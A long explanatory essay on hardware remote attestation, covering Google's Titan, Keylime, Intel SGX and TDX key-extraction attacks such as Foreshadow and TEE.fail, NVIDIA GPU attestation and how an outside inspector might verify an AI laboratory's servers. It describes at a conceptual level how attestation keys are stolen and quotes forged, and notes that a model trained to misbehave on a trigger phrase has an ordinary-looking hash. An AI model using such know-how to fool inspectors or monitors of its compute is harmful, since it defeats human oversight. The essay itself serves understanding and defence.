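Google also uses sealing. According to Google, each server needs a private key to communicate with the rest of the fleet, and a Google-designed security chip called Titan releases that key only if the server has started the intended software. A server's ability to use its key therefore shows indirectly that it started correctly.

Updates don't lock Google's servers out of their keys, because the system that starts an update can identify the new software in advance. If researchers find a flaw in kernel A, Google installs kernel B, issues a new key that Titan will release only to kernel B, and then revokes the old key. A server still running kernel A can't use the new key, so it gets no work until it is repaired.

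Titan's own firmware could also have a flaw, and an attacker might reinstall an old version that still has a valid signature. To prevent this, Titan derives its encryption keys from the firmware's version number. Version 8 can obtain its own key and all earlier ones, but version 7 can't obtain version 8's. After fixing a flaw in version 7, Google encrypts each server's new private key so that only version 8 or later can read it.

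### Building a list with Keylime

An organisation without Google's management system can use Keylime, the open-source verifier for Linux. Peters and Almasi (2021) reported that IBM was using it to check the firmware and operating system on its cloud servers before customers' work could run there. IBM withdrew servers that failed. It planned to extend the checks to its whole cloud fleet and later to add IMA's measurements of programs.

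Keylime includes a tool that can generate a list of accepted hashes from a package repository, the store of software from which Linux machines install updates. A company whose servers install only from its own repository can generate the new list from the same packages before sending out an update. Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* recommends creating the list on an encrypted computer that is permanently cut off from the internet, since malware on that computer could add its own files' hashes to the list.

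Keylime can react quickly when it finds an unknown program. In a test for *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), the researchers ran a script that wasn't on the list. Keylime detected it in under a second, and the other servers cut their encrypted connections to the machine within about three seconds. The test measured the speed of the response to one deliberate violation, and the researchers didn't try to evade detection.

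Linux vendors now support this kind of monitoring in their products. Red Hat's *Enabling remote attestation with IMA measurement* provides a signed sample policy that specifies what Linux should measure for Keylime, and in December 2025 SUSE published a guide to running Keylime on SUSE Linux Micro.

### False alarms, gaps and bypasses

Most attestation failures at Google come from bugs in software rollouts, though the company gives no failure rate. If failures rise during a rollout, Google's systems automatically stop it and alert engineers. The systems also try to reinstall the software on each failed server.

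False alarms do much less harm when the provider can simply reinstall the server. Suppose an update goes wrong on 100 of 10,000 servers, setting off false alarms, and an intruder has altered one other. The provider can take all 101 servers out of use and reinstall them without first finding out which alarm is real. It loses some computing time on the 100 servers that no intruder had altered.

Keylime has a similar problem with updates. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected operating system updates made healthy machines fail attestation. The experiments also found five weaknesses that let attackers evade IMA-based detection. According to the paper, automatically generated policies reduced these problems, but the verifier still had to monitor the machines continuously.

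Keylime lets users exclude some files from checking to reduce false alarms. This can be useful for folders whose contents change constantly, but an attacker who knows about the exclusions can put a program where the verifier won't check it.

Windows PCs can also fail attestation for reasons unrelated to an attack. *Attestation readiness verifier for TPM reliability* (Choudhary, 2025) describes a tool Microsoft introduced in March 2025 that simulates the verification of a PC's startup log to find reliability problems in advance. According to Microsoft, Intune may also be unable to attest a PC that is missing its attestation certificate.

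Cloud providers appear to check their own servers routinely. Thousands of servers in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, go through maintenance every day, and Microsoft verifies each one before it can accept customers' work again. Published figures on how many company laptops attest are much harder to find. *Evolution of Remote Attestation*, a 2026 review of 110 publications by Wegscheider, Hilbig and Schreck, describes hardware-backed attestation as still limited in systems that check a device before granting access. These systems often rely on the device's own software to report its condition, and a compromised operating system can falsify that report. The review also found significant gaps for devices that employees own themselves, where the company loses the advantage of owning the devices it verifies.

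### What Windows 11 changed

Windows 11, released in October 2021, officially requires TPM 2.0. Microsoft had already required the chip in most new PCs since 2016, so the new requirement mainly affected older machines and PCs whose owners had left the TPM switched off. Software companies could now expect a working TPM on almost any Windows 11 PC, which made it easier for game publishers to require one.

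The requirement is that the chip be present, and Windows can use a TPM for BitLocker and for signing in without sending a quote to anyone. The requirement also didn't produce the firmware reference values that Garrett had asked for. Some Windows machines still can't attest for Intune, including Azure virtual machines and Microsoft's Cloud PCs, which run in a data centre and send only the screen image to the employee.

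A bank could in principle check the same few facts about its customers' PCs that a company checks about its employees' laptops. But it would learn nothing about malware that started after Windows, and it would need another method for customers with Macs or Linux. It also couldn't require BitLocker or repair a customer's PC the way an employer can. I think these limits, more than a shortage of chips, explain why health attestation has remained mostly a tool for companies.

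### The AI laboratory and the outside inspector

Companies and cloud providers have three advantages: they control which software their machines receive, they have no wish to cheat, and they can repair or replace a machine that fails. An AI laboratory that owns its cluster has all three. It writes or selects the training software, can approve each firmware update from its suppliers before installing it, and wants to know if someone has tampered with a server. It can also take a suspect server out of use for an hour. A laboratory that rents its servers shares control of the software with the cloud provider, so it relies on the provider for some of the reference values. One of a laboratory's own administrators might try to steal a model, but the laboratory as a whole still wants accurate reports.

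An outside inspector has none of these advantages unless an agreement grants them. The laboratory decides what to install and may want to hide some of it. Under a policy like Google's, the inspector would learn only that the servers match the laboratory's own plans, so he would have to examine the software or trust someone who had.

Failed checks would also be harder to resolve. If 101 servers failed after an update, the laboratory could truthfully say that such failures are usually caused by bugs. Even if it agreed to reinstall the servers' software, the inspector still wouldn't know what they had been running before.

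## Intel SGX: withdrawal from PCs and stolen attestation keys

A bank doesn't choose the software on its customers' PCs, so it can't generate a policy for them as Google does for its servers. It could still assess a customer's PC if it only had to check a small piece of software that the bank had supplied. Intel offered this in 2015 with Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a processor feature that lets a program run partly inside an enclave and attest to that enclave alone.

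SGX greatly reduced the problem of the long list. But researchers repeatedly extracted the keys that sign its attestations, and anyone with such a key can attest to software that never ran.

### One enclave instead of a whole PC

An enclave is part of an ordinary program, much like an agent under Palladium. The operating system loads it and gives it processor time but can't read its contents. According to *SGAxe*, a 2020 paper on breaking SGX, the processor encrypts the enclave's memory, adds a code that reveals tampering, and keeps the keys inaccessible to software.

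The processor hashes the enclave's starting code and data as they load. A second hash identifies the developer who signed the enclave. With SGX, the bank has to recognise only one measurement, which it can calculate in advance because it wrote the enclave, whereas a verifier of IBM's Linux desktop in 2004 would have had to recognise 500 to 600.

The developer has to divide the program into a protected and an unprotected part, which software firms had refused to do for Palladium. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, the first version limited enclaves to 128 MB of memory. Intel makes no promises about bugs in the developer's own code, and the hash doesn't reveal them.

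The bank no longer has to trust Windows, but it now depends more heavily on Intel. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on SGX by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, lists what remains in the TCB: the processor, its microcode (low-level instructions that Intel can update), several enclaves that Intel wrote, and part of Intel's software development kit. A flaw in any of these can affect every bank's enclave at once.

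### From a fused key to a signed quote

At the factory, Intel burns a root provisioning key into each processor's fuses and keeps a copy. On current servers, the chain from that key to a quote goes like this:

1. The processor combines the root key with the version numbers of its microcode and other security components. The result is a key for one processor at one patch level.
2. An Intel enclave turns this into a signing key, the provisioning certification key (PCK). Intel can calculate the same key from its copy of the root, so it can issue a certificate for the public half that states the patch level.
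3. A second Intel enclave, the Quoting Enclave, creates an attestation key, and the PCK signs its public half.
4. The bank's enclave asks the processor for a report containing its two hashes. The Quoting Enclave checks that the report came from the same processor.
5. The Quoting Enclave signs the hashes with the attestation key. This is the quote.
6. The bank follows the signatures back to Intel's certificate, compares the hashes with its own, and decides whether the patch level is acceptable.

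On PCs, Intel used the anonymous EPID scheme instead. The processor obtained its attestation key from an Intel server and sealed it so that only the Quoting Enclave could use it.

In both versions, the bank receives only signatures and never communicates directly with the processor's hardware, so anyone who has the attestation key or the PCK can impersonate the Quoting Enclave.

### Why 4K discs stopped playing on new PCs

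The best-known use of SGX on PCs was protecting films, which was also where Palladium had started. The Blu-ray Disc Association required SGX to play 4K discs on a PC, according to gHacks' *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (2022). CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only program licensed to play them.

Intel then dropped SGX from its consumer chips. The data sheets for its 11th- and 12th-generation Core desktop processors list it as deprecated, and Intel confirms in a support article that PCs with those chips or newer ones can't play 4K discs, though they can still play 1080p discs. In a statement quoted in What Hi-Fi?'s *Intel discontinues support for UHD Blu-ray discs in its newest PC chips*, CyberLink said it was no longer feasible to support 4K discs on newer processors and versions of Windows. An owner who replaced her PC could therefore be unable to play 4K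 discs she already owned.

Intel's support article doesn't say why the company removed SGX. Unmitigated Risk blames weak demand, arguing that desktop DRM was not enough to sustain the technology. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on protecting enclaves from physical attacks, says performance was part of the reason. Hackaday's *SGX Deprecation Prevents PC Playback Of 4K Blu-ray Discs* mentions the many vulnerabilities researchers had found by then but doesn't claim that they caused the decision.

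Weak demand is the most convincing of these explanations, though nobody outside Intel can confirm it. The vulnerabilities can't be the whole reason, because they also affected servers, where Intel kept SGX. Intel used the Rocket Lake design in 11th-generation Core chips without SGX and in a small server chip, the Xeon E-2334, with it. That looks more like a decision based on which customers wanted SGX than the result of a technical obstacle.

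On servers, Intel also added Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protects a whole virtual machine. Developers don't have to split their programs, but the TCB again includes the virtual machine's operating system, so the verifier has to judge that too. TDX relies on the same PCK as SGX.

Servers also needed far more protected memory than PCs. Intel raised the limit from 512 MB to 1 TB by adopting a simpler form of memory encryption (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *Poster*, 2026). It no longer detected all tampering, and the same data at the same address always produced the same ciphertext. Attackers exploited this change in 2025.

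### Foreshadow and SGAxe

Foreshadow, an attack published in August 2018, let an attacker read an enclave's memory and obtain the machine's attestation key using only software running on that machine. The most powerful version required control of the operating system, but SGX was supposed to withstand attackers who had that control.

Foreshadow affected SGX on three generations of Intel chips, released from 2015 to 2017. Intel responded with microcode that clears leftover data when an enclave stops running. To regain full trust, an owner also had to turn off Hyper-Threading, which lets one processor core run two programs at once and makes many programs faster.

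*SgxPectre Attacks* (2018) describes another software-only attack that could extract the same keys. The attack depended on patterns in the enclave's code, so developers could prevent it by rebuilding their enclaves with safer tools. They could not prevent Foreshadow this way, because it let an attacker read an enclave's data without running its code.

SGAxe followed in 2020 and also required no special equipment. According to Defuse.ca's *Risk analysis of Intel SGX and other TEEs*, SGAxe used a flaw called CacheOut to leak the keys needed to forge attestations. Intel's existing patches for earlier flaws of the same general type were incomplete. CacheOut also affected some chips from 2018 and 2019 that had been safe from Foreshadow. Intel issued another microcode update.

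### What a stolen key can sign

Suppose a hospital group spreads its patient records evenly over 10,000 servers, each of which handles them inside an enclave. A dishonest operator who breaks into one enclave and reads its memory gets one ten-thousandth of the records. But if he extracts that server's attestation key, he can sign quotes containing the correct hashes for as many nonexistent servers as he likes. The hospitals would then send records to programs whose memory he can read.

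Van Schaik and colleagues ran SGX enclaves in an emulator, outside SGX, and used a stolen key to make them pass attestation. The emulator worked on almost any computer, including ones with AMD, ARM and Apple processors. They replaced Intel's Quoting Enclave with a Python script.

EPID's unlinkable signatures would hide that these servers shared one key. Each key that Intel revokes also slows EPID attestation. Van Schaik and colleagues calculated that publishing about 720,000 stolen keys from one group of processors would make each attestation in that group take about an hour, or roughly five milliseconds per key. They estimated that such an attack would cost $36 million, or $50 per machine.

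### How Intel restores trust

Intel had expected to need repairs. One of its engineers, Anati (2016), gave a talk on the importance of TCB updates almost two years before Foreshadow. The process, called TCB recovery, has four steps:

1. Intel writes new microcode that closes the flaw and raises the version number.
2. Makers of PCs and motherboards include it in a firmware update, which owners install.
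3. The processor derives new keys for the new version and obtains a new attestation key.
4. Intel starts to report machines with the old version as out of date.

As with Google's Titan chip, the old version can't derive the new version's keys, so a thief who has the old attestation key doesn't get the new one. But the old key still produces valid signatures for the old version. Recovery therefore protects only verifiers that reject the old version, and those verifiers also reject honest owners who haven't updated.

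The second step is slow. SGX assumes that the operating system may be hostile, so Intel doesn't rely on it to deliver the microcode. Van Schaik and colleagues examined firmware updates from six manufacturers and found about 5,300 cases in which an update first fixed a given attestation-breaking flaw on a given product. HP's median delay after a flaw became public was 25 days, and Lenovo's was 125. The median of the six manufacturers' medians was 52 days.

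The real delays were longer, because the survey measured when an update became available and left out products that never received one. Many owners never install firmware updates, since the process is manual and a failure can disable the PC. By comparison, an earlier study found that software makers had released fixes for 78.8% of security flaws by the day the flaws became public.

Cubist's company blog gives a much longer figure of a year or more from discovery to patch. The two figures are compatible because researchers normally tell Intel about a flaw months before publishing it.

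### Secret Network and the two months of misplaced trust

A flaw called ÆPIC Leak shows how long vulnerable machines can keep passing attestation after a flaw becomes public. Its discoverers told Intel on 5 December 2021 and published it on 9 August 2022, according to the website SGX.Fail. Intel planned to finish TCB recovery by 7 March 2023, seven months after publication. Until then, its attestation service would keep reporting vulnerable machines as trusted, to give manufacturers time to update them.

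Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' transactions private, relied on those reports. Every participating server held the same master key inside an SGX enclave, so an attacker who broke one enclave could read everyone's transactions. The network was worth about $150 million in October 2022.

The researchers bought an affected server and joined the network by following its ordinary instructions. They didn't need the deposit of about $35,000 required of servers that propose new transactions. Intel's service reported the server as trusted, the network sent it the master key, and the researchers extracted both that key and the server's attestation key. They decrypted only their own transactions and later disposed of the master key.

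Secret's developers learned of the problem on 1 October and blocked all new servers on 4 October, 56 days after the flaw became public. In November they reopened registration to processors without the flaw. Intel brought its recovery date forward to 29 November for some machines, but left some popular servers and desktops until January.

The developers estimated that 4% of the servers that had joined by then were potentially vulnerable. This estimate is probably too low, because an attacker could have copied the key to a vulnerable machine without registering it. The network also couldn't undo a leak, because its master key had been the same since it launched private transactions in 2020, and anyone who had copied the encrypted records could later read them with the leaked key. Nobody could use the master key to steal the network's ordinary funds, since SGX protected only its privacy.

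### PowerDVD accepts machines it knows are outdated

A software maker can accept a machine that Intel reports as out of date, as CyberLink did with PowerDVD. Its customers wanted to watch films, and many would not have known how to update their firmware. CyberLink would have lost some of them if it had required the update.

Van Schaik and colleagues ran PowerDVD on a PC from 2015 or 2016 that had never received the fix for Foreshadow. They extracted the PC's attestation key and used it to pass off their own program as a genuine enclave to CyberLink's server. The server sent them the keys for decrypting 4K discs. They could then play a disc with a different program on a Linux machine without SGX.

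After reporting this, the researchers expected PowerDVD to keep accepting outdated machines. CyberLink's position was especially difficult because new PCs had no SGX, so all of the program's users had older ones. The researchers suggested giving different disc keys to small groups of customers. If a pirated film appeared, CyberLink could find the group whose key had leaked and revoke that key.

The bank faced the same choice with its list of accepted hashes. The list is much shorter with SGX, but a mistake is more serious because an attacker with a stolen attestation key can choose what the verifier sees, whereas a flaw in an old program may never be exploited.

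### Cheap devices between the processor and its memory

In 2025, three groups of attacks reached server processors through their memory. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot:

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Physical | Physical | Physical |
| Cost of equipment | About $1,000 | Under $50 | Under $1,000 |
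| Intel servers affected | 3rd-generation Xeon | 3rd-generation Xeon | 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| What the researchers obtained | SGX attestation key | Secrets from protected memory | Intel's PCK, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| Affected products | Phala, Secret, Crust, IntegriTEE | Intel SGX and AMD SEV | BuilderNet, Phala's dstack, Secret |

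*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) had already used an interposer to observe which memory addresses an enclave accessed. Chuang and colleagues report that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons, so a hobbyist could now carry out the kind of attack that had previously required a well-funded laboratory.

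WireTap and TEE.fail only observed the encrypted data. Because the new encryption always produced the same result for the same data at the same address, an observer could tell when a value reappeared. Software that creates signatures repeats values in a pattern that depends on its secret key, so the repetitions revealed the key. According to *TEE Anchor*, the older SGX on PCs resisted such attacks because its encryption changed with every write to memory.

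Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, explains that WireTap obtained the Quoting Enclave's attestation key. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the extraction took less than 45 minutes. Battering RAM went beyond observation, using an interposer that could make two memory addresses lead to the same place. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as calling it mainly an attack on integrity.

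TEE.fail, published in October, is the most serious for attestation because it obtained the PCK. This key certifies attestation keys, so anyone who holds it can certify new ones and sign false reports for both SGX and TDX. The researchers took it from machines that Intel listed as fully up to date, so a verifier that rejected every outdated machine would still have accepted their forgeries.

The researchers tried the forgeries on real products. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain's infrastructure, handles millions of dollars a month and uses TDX so that users don't have to trust the people who run its servers. A dishonest operator could have read its secrets and traded ahead of its users without detection. On Secret Network, the researchers could extract a server's private key directly from its enclave and use it to obtain the master key. This required no forgery, so better protection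 for attestation keys alone would not have prevented it.

### "Out of scope"

Intel replied that it doesn't promise SGX and TDX will withstand such physical attacks. In its announcement *TEE.fail* (28 October 2025), it said the new research didn't change its earlier statement that these attacks were out of scope. AMD took the same position, and SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue mitigations. Intel indicated that it couldn't change the memory encryption of existing processors through microcode, so TCB recovery can't fix the flaw.

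The exclusion predates the attacks. Chuang and colleagues cite documents from 2020 to 2022 in which Intel and AMD said that their server products did not fully protect against someone with physical access. But researchers had understood SGX differently when it was mainly a PC feature. The 2019 memory-bus paper describes the standard SGX threat model as one that trusts only the processor package and the protected program, so the attacker may control all other hardware. On a PC, the attacker was often the owner, who had physical access.

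The exclusion makes sense for a company that rents a server from a large cloud provider, because it mostly worries about malicious software and other customers and can rely on the provider's physical security. It makes much less sense for a network like Secret, which anyone can join with a server at home. Many such networks use enclaves to avoid trusting the operator, but an "up to date" status reflects only the machine's patches, not who can open its case. An inspector who distrusts a data centre's owner has the same problem.

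### What the attacks mean for NVIDIA's GPUs

NVIDIA's AI chips have their own protection, called Confidential Computing, and their own attestation. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) says that TEE.fail defeats the protections of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. This is correct about the result but could mislead readers about how TEE.fail achieved it.

Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it came from their own. They don't report extracting any key from an NVIDIA chip. In the systems they tested, the verifier relied on a TDX quote to show that the GPU's attestation came from a protected machine, and they could forge that quote with the stolen Intel key. They used this method to run an application for programming notebooks and another that gives users access to a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's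 attestation while running with no protection.

The attack is a version of the relay described in the first section. NVIDIA's signatures remained valid, but they couldn't show which computer the GPU was in. A verifier that relies on a processor's attestation to link the GPU to a computer can no longer trust that link once the processor's key leaks.

### Attacks and defences in 2026

The blog Unmitigated Risk lists several newer attacks. In the one closest to SGX's root of trust, on 31 March 2026, a researcher named Ermolov extracted what the blog calls the SGX Global Wrapping Key from a Gemini Lake processor. Intel can't patch this because the key is in the hardware's fuses. The attack shows that the root of trust can fail, leaving TCB recovery with nothing secure from which to derive new keys. Gemini Lake is an older, low-power PC chip, so the result doesn't show that the same attack would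 work on a current Xeon.

StackWarp, from January, interferes with protected virtual machines on AMD processors of the first through fifth Zen generations. TDXRay reconstructs, word for word, what users typed to a language model inside a TDX virtual machine. It does this without breaking encryption, by observing how the software that splits text into pieces uses the processor's cache. Users' words can therefore leak even when the attestation is accurate and the right program is running on a genuine chip.

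The memory problem had no general fix by September 2026. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for one as unrealistic, because chip makers would have to redesign the encryption hardware inside the processor. It proposes instead that organisations endorse machines, so that a verifier doesn't rely on the chip's attestation alone.

Several blockchain networks have started to add similar checks. Some require evidence that a server is in a known cloud data centre. A stricter method accepts only processors on a list, after someone has confirmed that each is in a secure place. This gives up the anonymity EPID offered, and the verifier must again maintain a list, of machines instead of software.

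Keeping a processor in a locked room protects its keys only from the day it arrives. Elod pointed out in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a question on Intel's support forum, that someone could have extracted the PCK months earlier, for instance before selling the processor second-hand, and kept it for later use. Elod asked whether a physical audit and a seal could rule this out, and how to give such a processor a new key. Neither an audit nor a seal can reveal whether someone copied the key beforehand, so a buyer would need a trustworthy record of the processor's history from the factory onwards.

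## Reference values for an AI server

Even if a processor is genuine and nobody has stolen its keys, an inspector still has to recognise the measurements it reports. An AI server should be easier to check than a stranger's PC, because a few suppliers build thousands of nearly identical machines for one job. But the lab using it may change its code every week and keep that code secret, and much of the server's behaviour depends on data.

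Take a server with Intel processors that support TDX and eight NVIDIA GPUs. The AI software runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host system underneath can't read it. A verifier who wanted to know everything about this server would have to recognise all of the following:

| Part of the server | Who could supply the reference value |
|---|---|
| Host firmware and the management controller's firmware | The server's manufacturer |
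| TDX module and processor microcode | Intel |
| Virtual machine image, including the Linux kernel and NVIDIA's driver | Whoever built the image |
| Firmware on the GPUs | NVIDIA |
| Firmware on the switches that connect the GPUs | NVIDIA |
| Firmware on the network cards | The cards' manufacturer |
| Container and software libraries | Whoever packaged them |
| GPU programs compiled while the server runs | Nobody in advance |
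| Training or serving code, and its configuration | The laboratory |
| Model weights | The laboratory |

A customer who rents the server can mostly ignore the first row, because TDX is designed to protect her virtual machine even from a hostile host. An inspector needs that row because the host controls which virtual machines start and which GPUs they get, so the server he checked at noon could have been doing something else an hour earlier.

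### How an NVIDIA GPU proves what it is running

The processor's report doesn't cover the GPUs. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a verifier needs both a TDX quote for the virtual machine and a separate report from the GPU. Intel describes two independent verifiers, its own service for the processor and NVIDIA's for the GPU.

NVIDIA has published only an outline of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out many of the details by intercepting messages between the driver and an H100 GPU. The GPU proves its state like this:

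1. At the factory, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into the GPU's fuses.
2. When the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signatures on its firmware. It then combines its fused secret with measurements of the firmware to create an attestation key.
3. A verifier program inside the virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates that leads from the attestation key to NVIDIA's root. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver might supply a false one, and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the others.
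4. The GPU signs a report containing 64 measurement records and the versions of its driver and VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card.
5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of reference values for those two versions and compares them with the records.
6. If everything matches, the user can let the GPU accept work.

NVIDIA calls each signed list a reference integrity manifest. These manifests provide much of what Garrett wanted when he asked hardware vendors to publish the hashes of what they ship. According to NVIDIA, they cover the GPU's hardware configuration, its firmware, its state during startup and operation, and the microcode that the driver loads onto it. A page on the IETF wiki lists separate manifests for each version of the driver, the VBIOS, the switches' firmware and the network cards' firmware. In April 2025, the manifest for one network card contained five measurements.

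NVIDIA keeps these lists short by omitting some values. Its network-card manifests include only the measurements that affect the device's security (*Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*). It also publishes TPM reference values for each release of a system's software and firmware, but only for PCRs that have the same value on every machine (*TPM Reference Measurements*).

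A company that uses NVIDIA's attestation service gives NVIDIA its IP address and the GPU's unique identity. NVIDIA says it deletes both once it no longer needs them. A developer that wanted to hide the location of its chips, even from NVIDIA, would need another way to check them.

### A modified driver that passed

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the driver's version and whether the measurements matched among the results of a GPU check. Passing the check may not mean that the driver is genuine. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that the GPU still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified kernel driver.

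A reply in the thread explained that the "driver" measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU's own small processors, not the driver itself, which runs on the main processor. The driver negotiates the keys that protect data travelling to the GPU, so an altered driver could leak them. The verifier therefore has to check the driver as part of the virtual machine, using the main processor's report. NVIDIA can vouch for the GPU's firmware, but whoever built the virtual machine image has to supply a reference value that covers the driver.

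Users also can't fully verify the connections between the GPUs. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested confidential virtual machines on a server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B300 GPUs. The GPUs exchange data through switches, and a host program called Fabric Manager controls how they are connected. The user of a virtual machine could verify the processor, each GPU's report and the apparent health of the connections, but not Fabric Manager, its configuration or the routing tables it had loaded into the switches.

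Yin and Wang suggest moving Fabric Manager into a virtual machine that can attest, and signing the routing tables. Until then, the verifier has to trust the host for this part of the server. They ran a bandwidth test in a confidential virtual machine with two GPUs, but a bug in the host's software prevented them from running work on all eight GPUs.

Genuine GPUs can also fail attestation. NVIDIA can repair some of its Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, by permanently disabling a faulty memory channel. The repair changes the GPU's measurements, and older drivers' manifests don't include the new values. NVIDIA lists five driver versions with this problem and recommends a later one that recognises the repair. It also suggests that customers show its notice to their security teams as confirmation that the failure isn't a breach. An inspector can't take the laboratory's word for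 the cause and should insist on the newer driver and a second check.

### Sixty million combinations, or 52 images

Suppose an inspector accepts six versions of each of ten items from the table. Six is realistic for the GPU driver, because NVIDIA's notice alone lists six releases from one series, but it is a guess for the other items. As with the Linux components, checking each item separately requires only 60 reference values, while checking a single hash of all ten could require about 60 million.

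The laboratory can avoid this by choosing one combination and freezing it. Linux can check every block of a read-only disk against a single hash, so one reference value covers the operating system, the driver, the libraries and any scripts. If the laboratory builds a new disk image every week, the inspector needs 52 values a year for the software in the image, and thousands of servers can share them. Any change to the disk is a failure, so nobody has to work out which file changed.

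The GPUs don't add much to the list either. Eight GPUs return 512 measurement records, but if they all run the same firmware, two manifests are enough to check them. Unfamiliar parts are also rare, because new AI server components usually arrive in large orders. But having few suppliers helps only if they publish the details. Google and AMD describe Google's TPU 8tx as the first cloud system to offer hardware-enforced confidential computing with Google's own AI chips, but TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that key security details remain unpublished.

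### Secret code that changes every week

Storing 52 hashes a year is easy, but somebody has to decide whether each one is acceptable. An inspector who needed two days to review each week's changes would spend 104 days a year on one laboratory's code. The inspector would also need permission to read that code, and the laboratory may consider its training methods its most valuable secret.

It isn't always obvious who should publish the expected hash. Scott, in *Can Attestation Follow in the Footsteps of TLS?*, gives the example of an organisation that runs the file-sharing program Nextcloud on Amazon's cloud. The program's developer, the organisation or a firm that adds plugins could produce the final image, and each one's image would have a different hash. An AI laboratory similarly combines other people's libraries with its own code, so its suppliers can't publish the hash of the final image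 because they have never seen it.

AI software often compiles small GPU programs while it runs, to suit the model and the size of the data, so these programs don't exist when the laboratory builds the image. (They are also called kernels, but are unrelated to the Linux kernel.) NVIDIA's manifests describe firmware and hardware, so they don't cover these programs. IMA wouldn't normally measure them either, because Linux handles them as data to send to the GPU. A verifier could accept the compiler's hash and trust the compiler's output, or the laboratory could compile everything in advance and prohibit new code, which would be less convenient and perhaps slower.

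Configuration can matter more than the code. Suppose a training program reads the number of steps from a file. With 10,000 steps it runs a small experiment, and with a million it trains a large model, but the program's hash is the same in both cases. The inspector therefore also needs to know the configuration, including any options that someone typed when starting the program.

The hash of a model's weights does not show how the model behaves. Two files that differ in a few numbers have unrelated hashes, even if the models behave almost identically. A model trained to misbehave when it sees a certain phrase also has an ordinary-looking hash, so someone has to test the model to learn what it does.

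### What confidential mode costs

A laboratory is more likely to accept these checks if they don't slow its servers much. Yin and Wang, who work at the confidential-computing vendor Phala, found that a B300 in confidential mode multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed, but that its throughput fell by 13% to 27% when it served language models.

The loss came from moving data. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's protected memory directly, so every transfer goes through an encrypted staging area. Each copy to the GPU took about 330 microseconds to set up, even for a few bytes, and copies that would normally overlap ran one at a time. Changing one scheduling option recovered 57% of the loss in one test. Loading a 59 GiB model took 287 seconds with the usual software and about 8 seconds with a loader written for confidential mode. Yin and Wang had the server for a limited time, so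 most of the B300 figures come from single runs and the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The cause is well supported, because they found the same pattern on three kinds of GPU.

### Apple's public list

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to handle requests that are too demanding for a phone. It designed PCC so that the phone can check an AI server before sending it anything. Apple originally ran PCC only on servers with its own chips and a reduced version of its own operating system.

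*Private Cloud Compute* explains how Apple made its servers' software predictable. A server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server, and it can't compile new code while running. It has no remote shell, the usual tool for administering a server, and no general logging. It gets new disk encryption keys at each restart, so nobody can recover what it stored before. These restrictions would be inconvenient on a research cluster, but they remove several of the difficulties described above.

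A request then works like this:

1. Apple adds the measurements of a new release to a public transparency log, a list that it can extend but can't alter without detection.
2. The phone receives the certificates and attested measurements of some servers that are ready to work.
3. It checks that the measurements match a release in the log.
4. It encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it.
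5. A server answers the request and deletes the user's data.

A transparency log works somewhat like a PCR. Each new entry changes a short summary value that depends on all the earlier entries. If Apple removed an old release, the summary would no longer match the copies other people had kept. The log is public, unlike a PCR. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone check the log's consistency, download the software behind each entry and run it in a virtual machine.

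The phone only has to confirm that Apple has publicly committed to a release, and researchers can check once, on behalf of everyone, whether the release is good. If Apple wanted to spy on one person with a special version, it would have to put that version in the log, where others could find it. It would also have trouble directing her requests to a particular server, because an outside relay hides her IP address and the request doesn't identify her.

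Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of adding it to the log, or sooner if an update becomes available. A phone could therefore trust a release for up to three months before researchers saw it. Apple could not later deny what it had run, which may deter it from cheating, but if it did cheat, the user's data would already have been exposed by then.

Researchers also have to work mostly from compiled programs, because Apple publishes only part of the source code. Their job would be easier with a reproducible build, in which the developer publishes the source code and exact instructions for compiling it, and anyone who follows them gets a file with the same hash. Without a reproducible build, a researcher can read the source code but can't be sure that the server's program came from it. Making a build reproducible is harder than it sounds, because compilers may include the date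 or a folder name in their output.

Publishing software doesn't make it free of flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* reported in July 2026 that one of the security firm's researchers had received $150,000 for finding a vulnerability that targeted PCC.

Apple also keeps the kind of hardware record that a buyer of second-hand SGX processors lacks. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components during manufacturing, seals the server and inspects it again at the data centre, where an outside observer monitors the process. Apple (2026) has published a SOC 3 report, a standard report on a company's controls, for the system that prepares these servers.

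### PCC moves to Google's data centres

In June 2026 Apple announced that PCC would also run on Google's servers, with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan chip. Apple no longer designs every part of the system, so it has to deal with more of the items listed at the start of this section. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* counts everything from the firmware to the applications as part of the TCB, and describes an append-only record that Apple keeps of all the Google hardware in the service.

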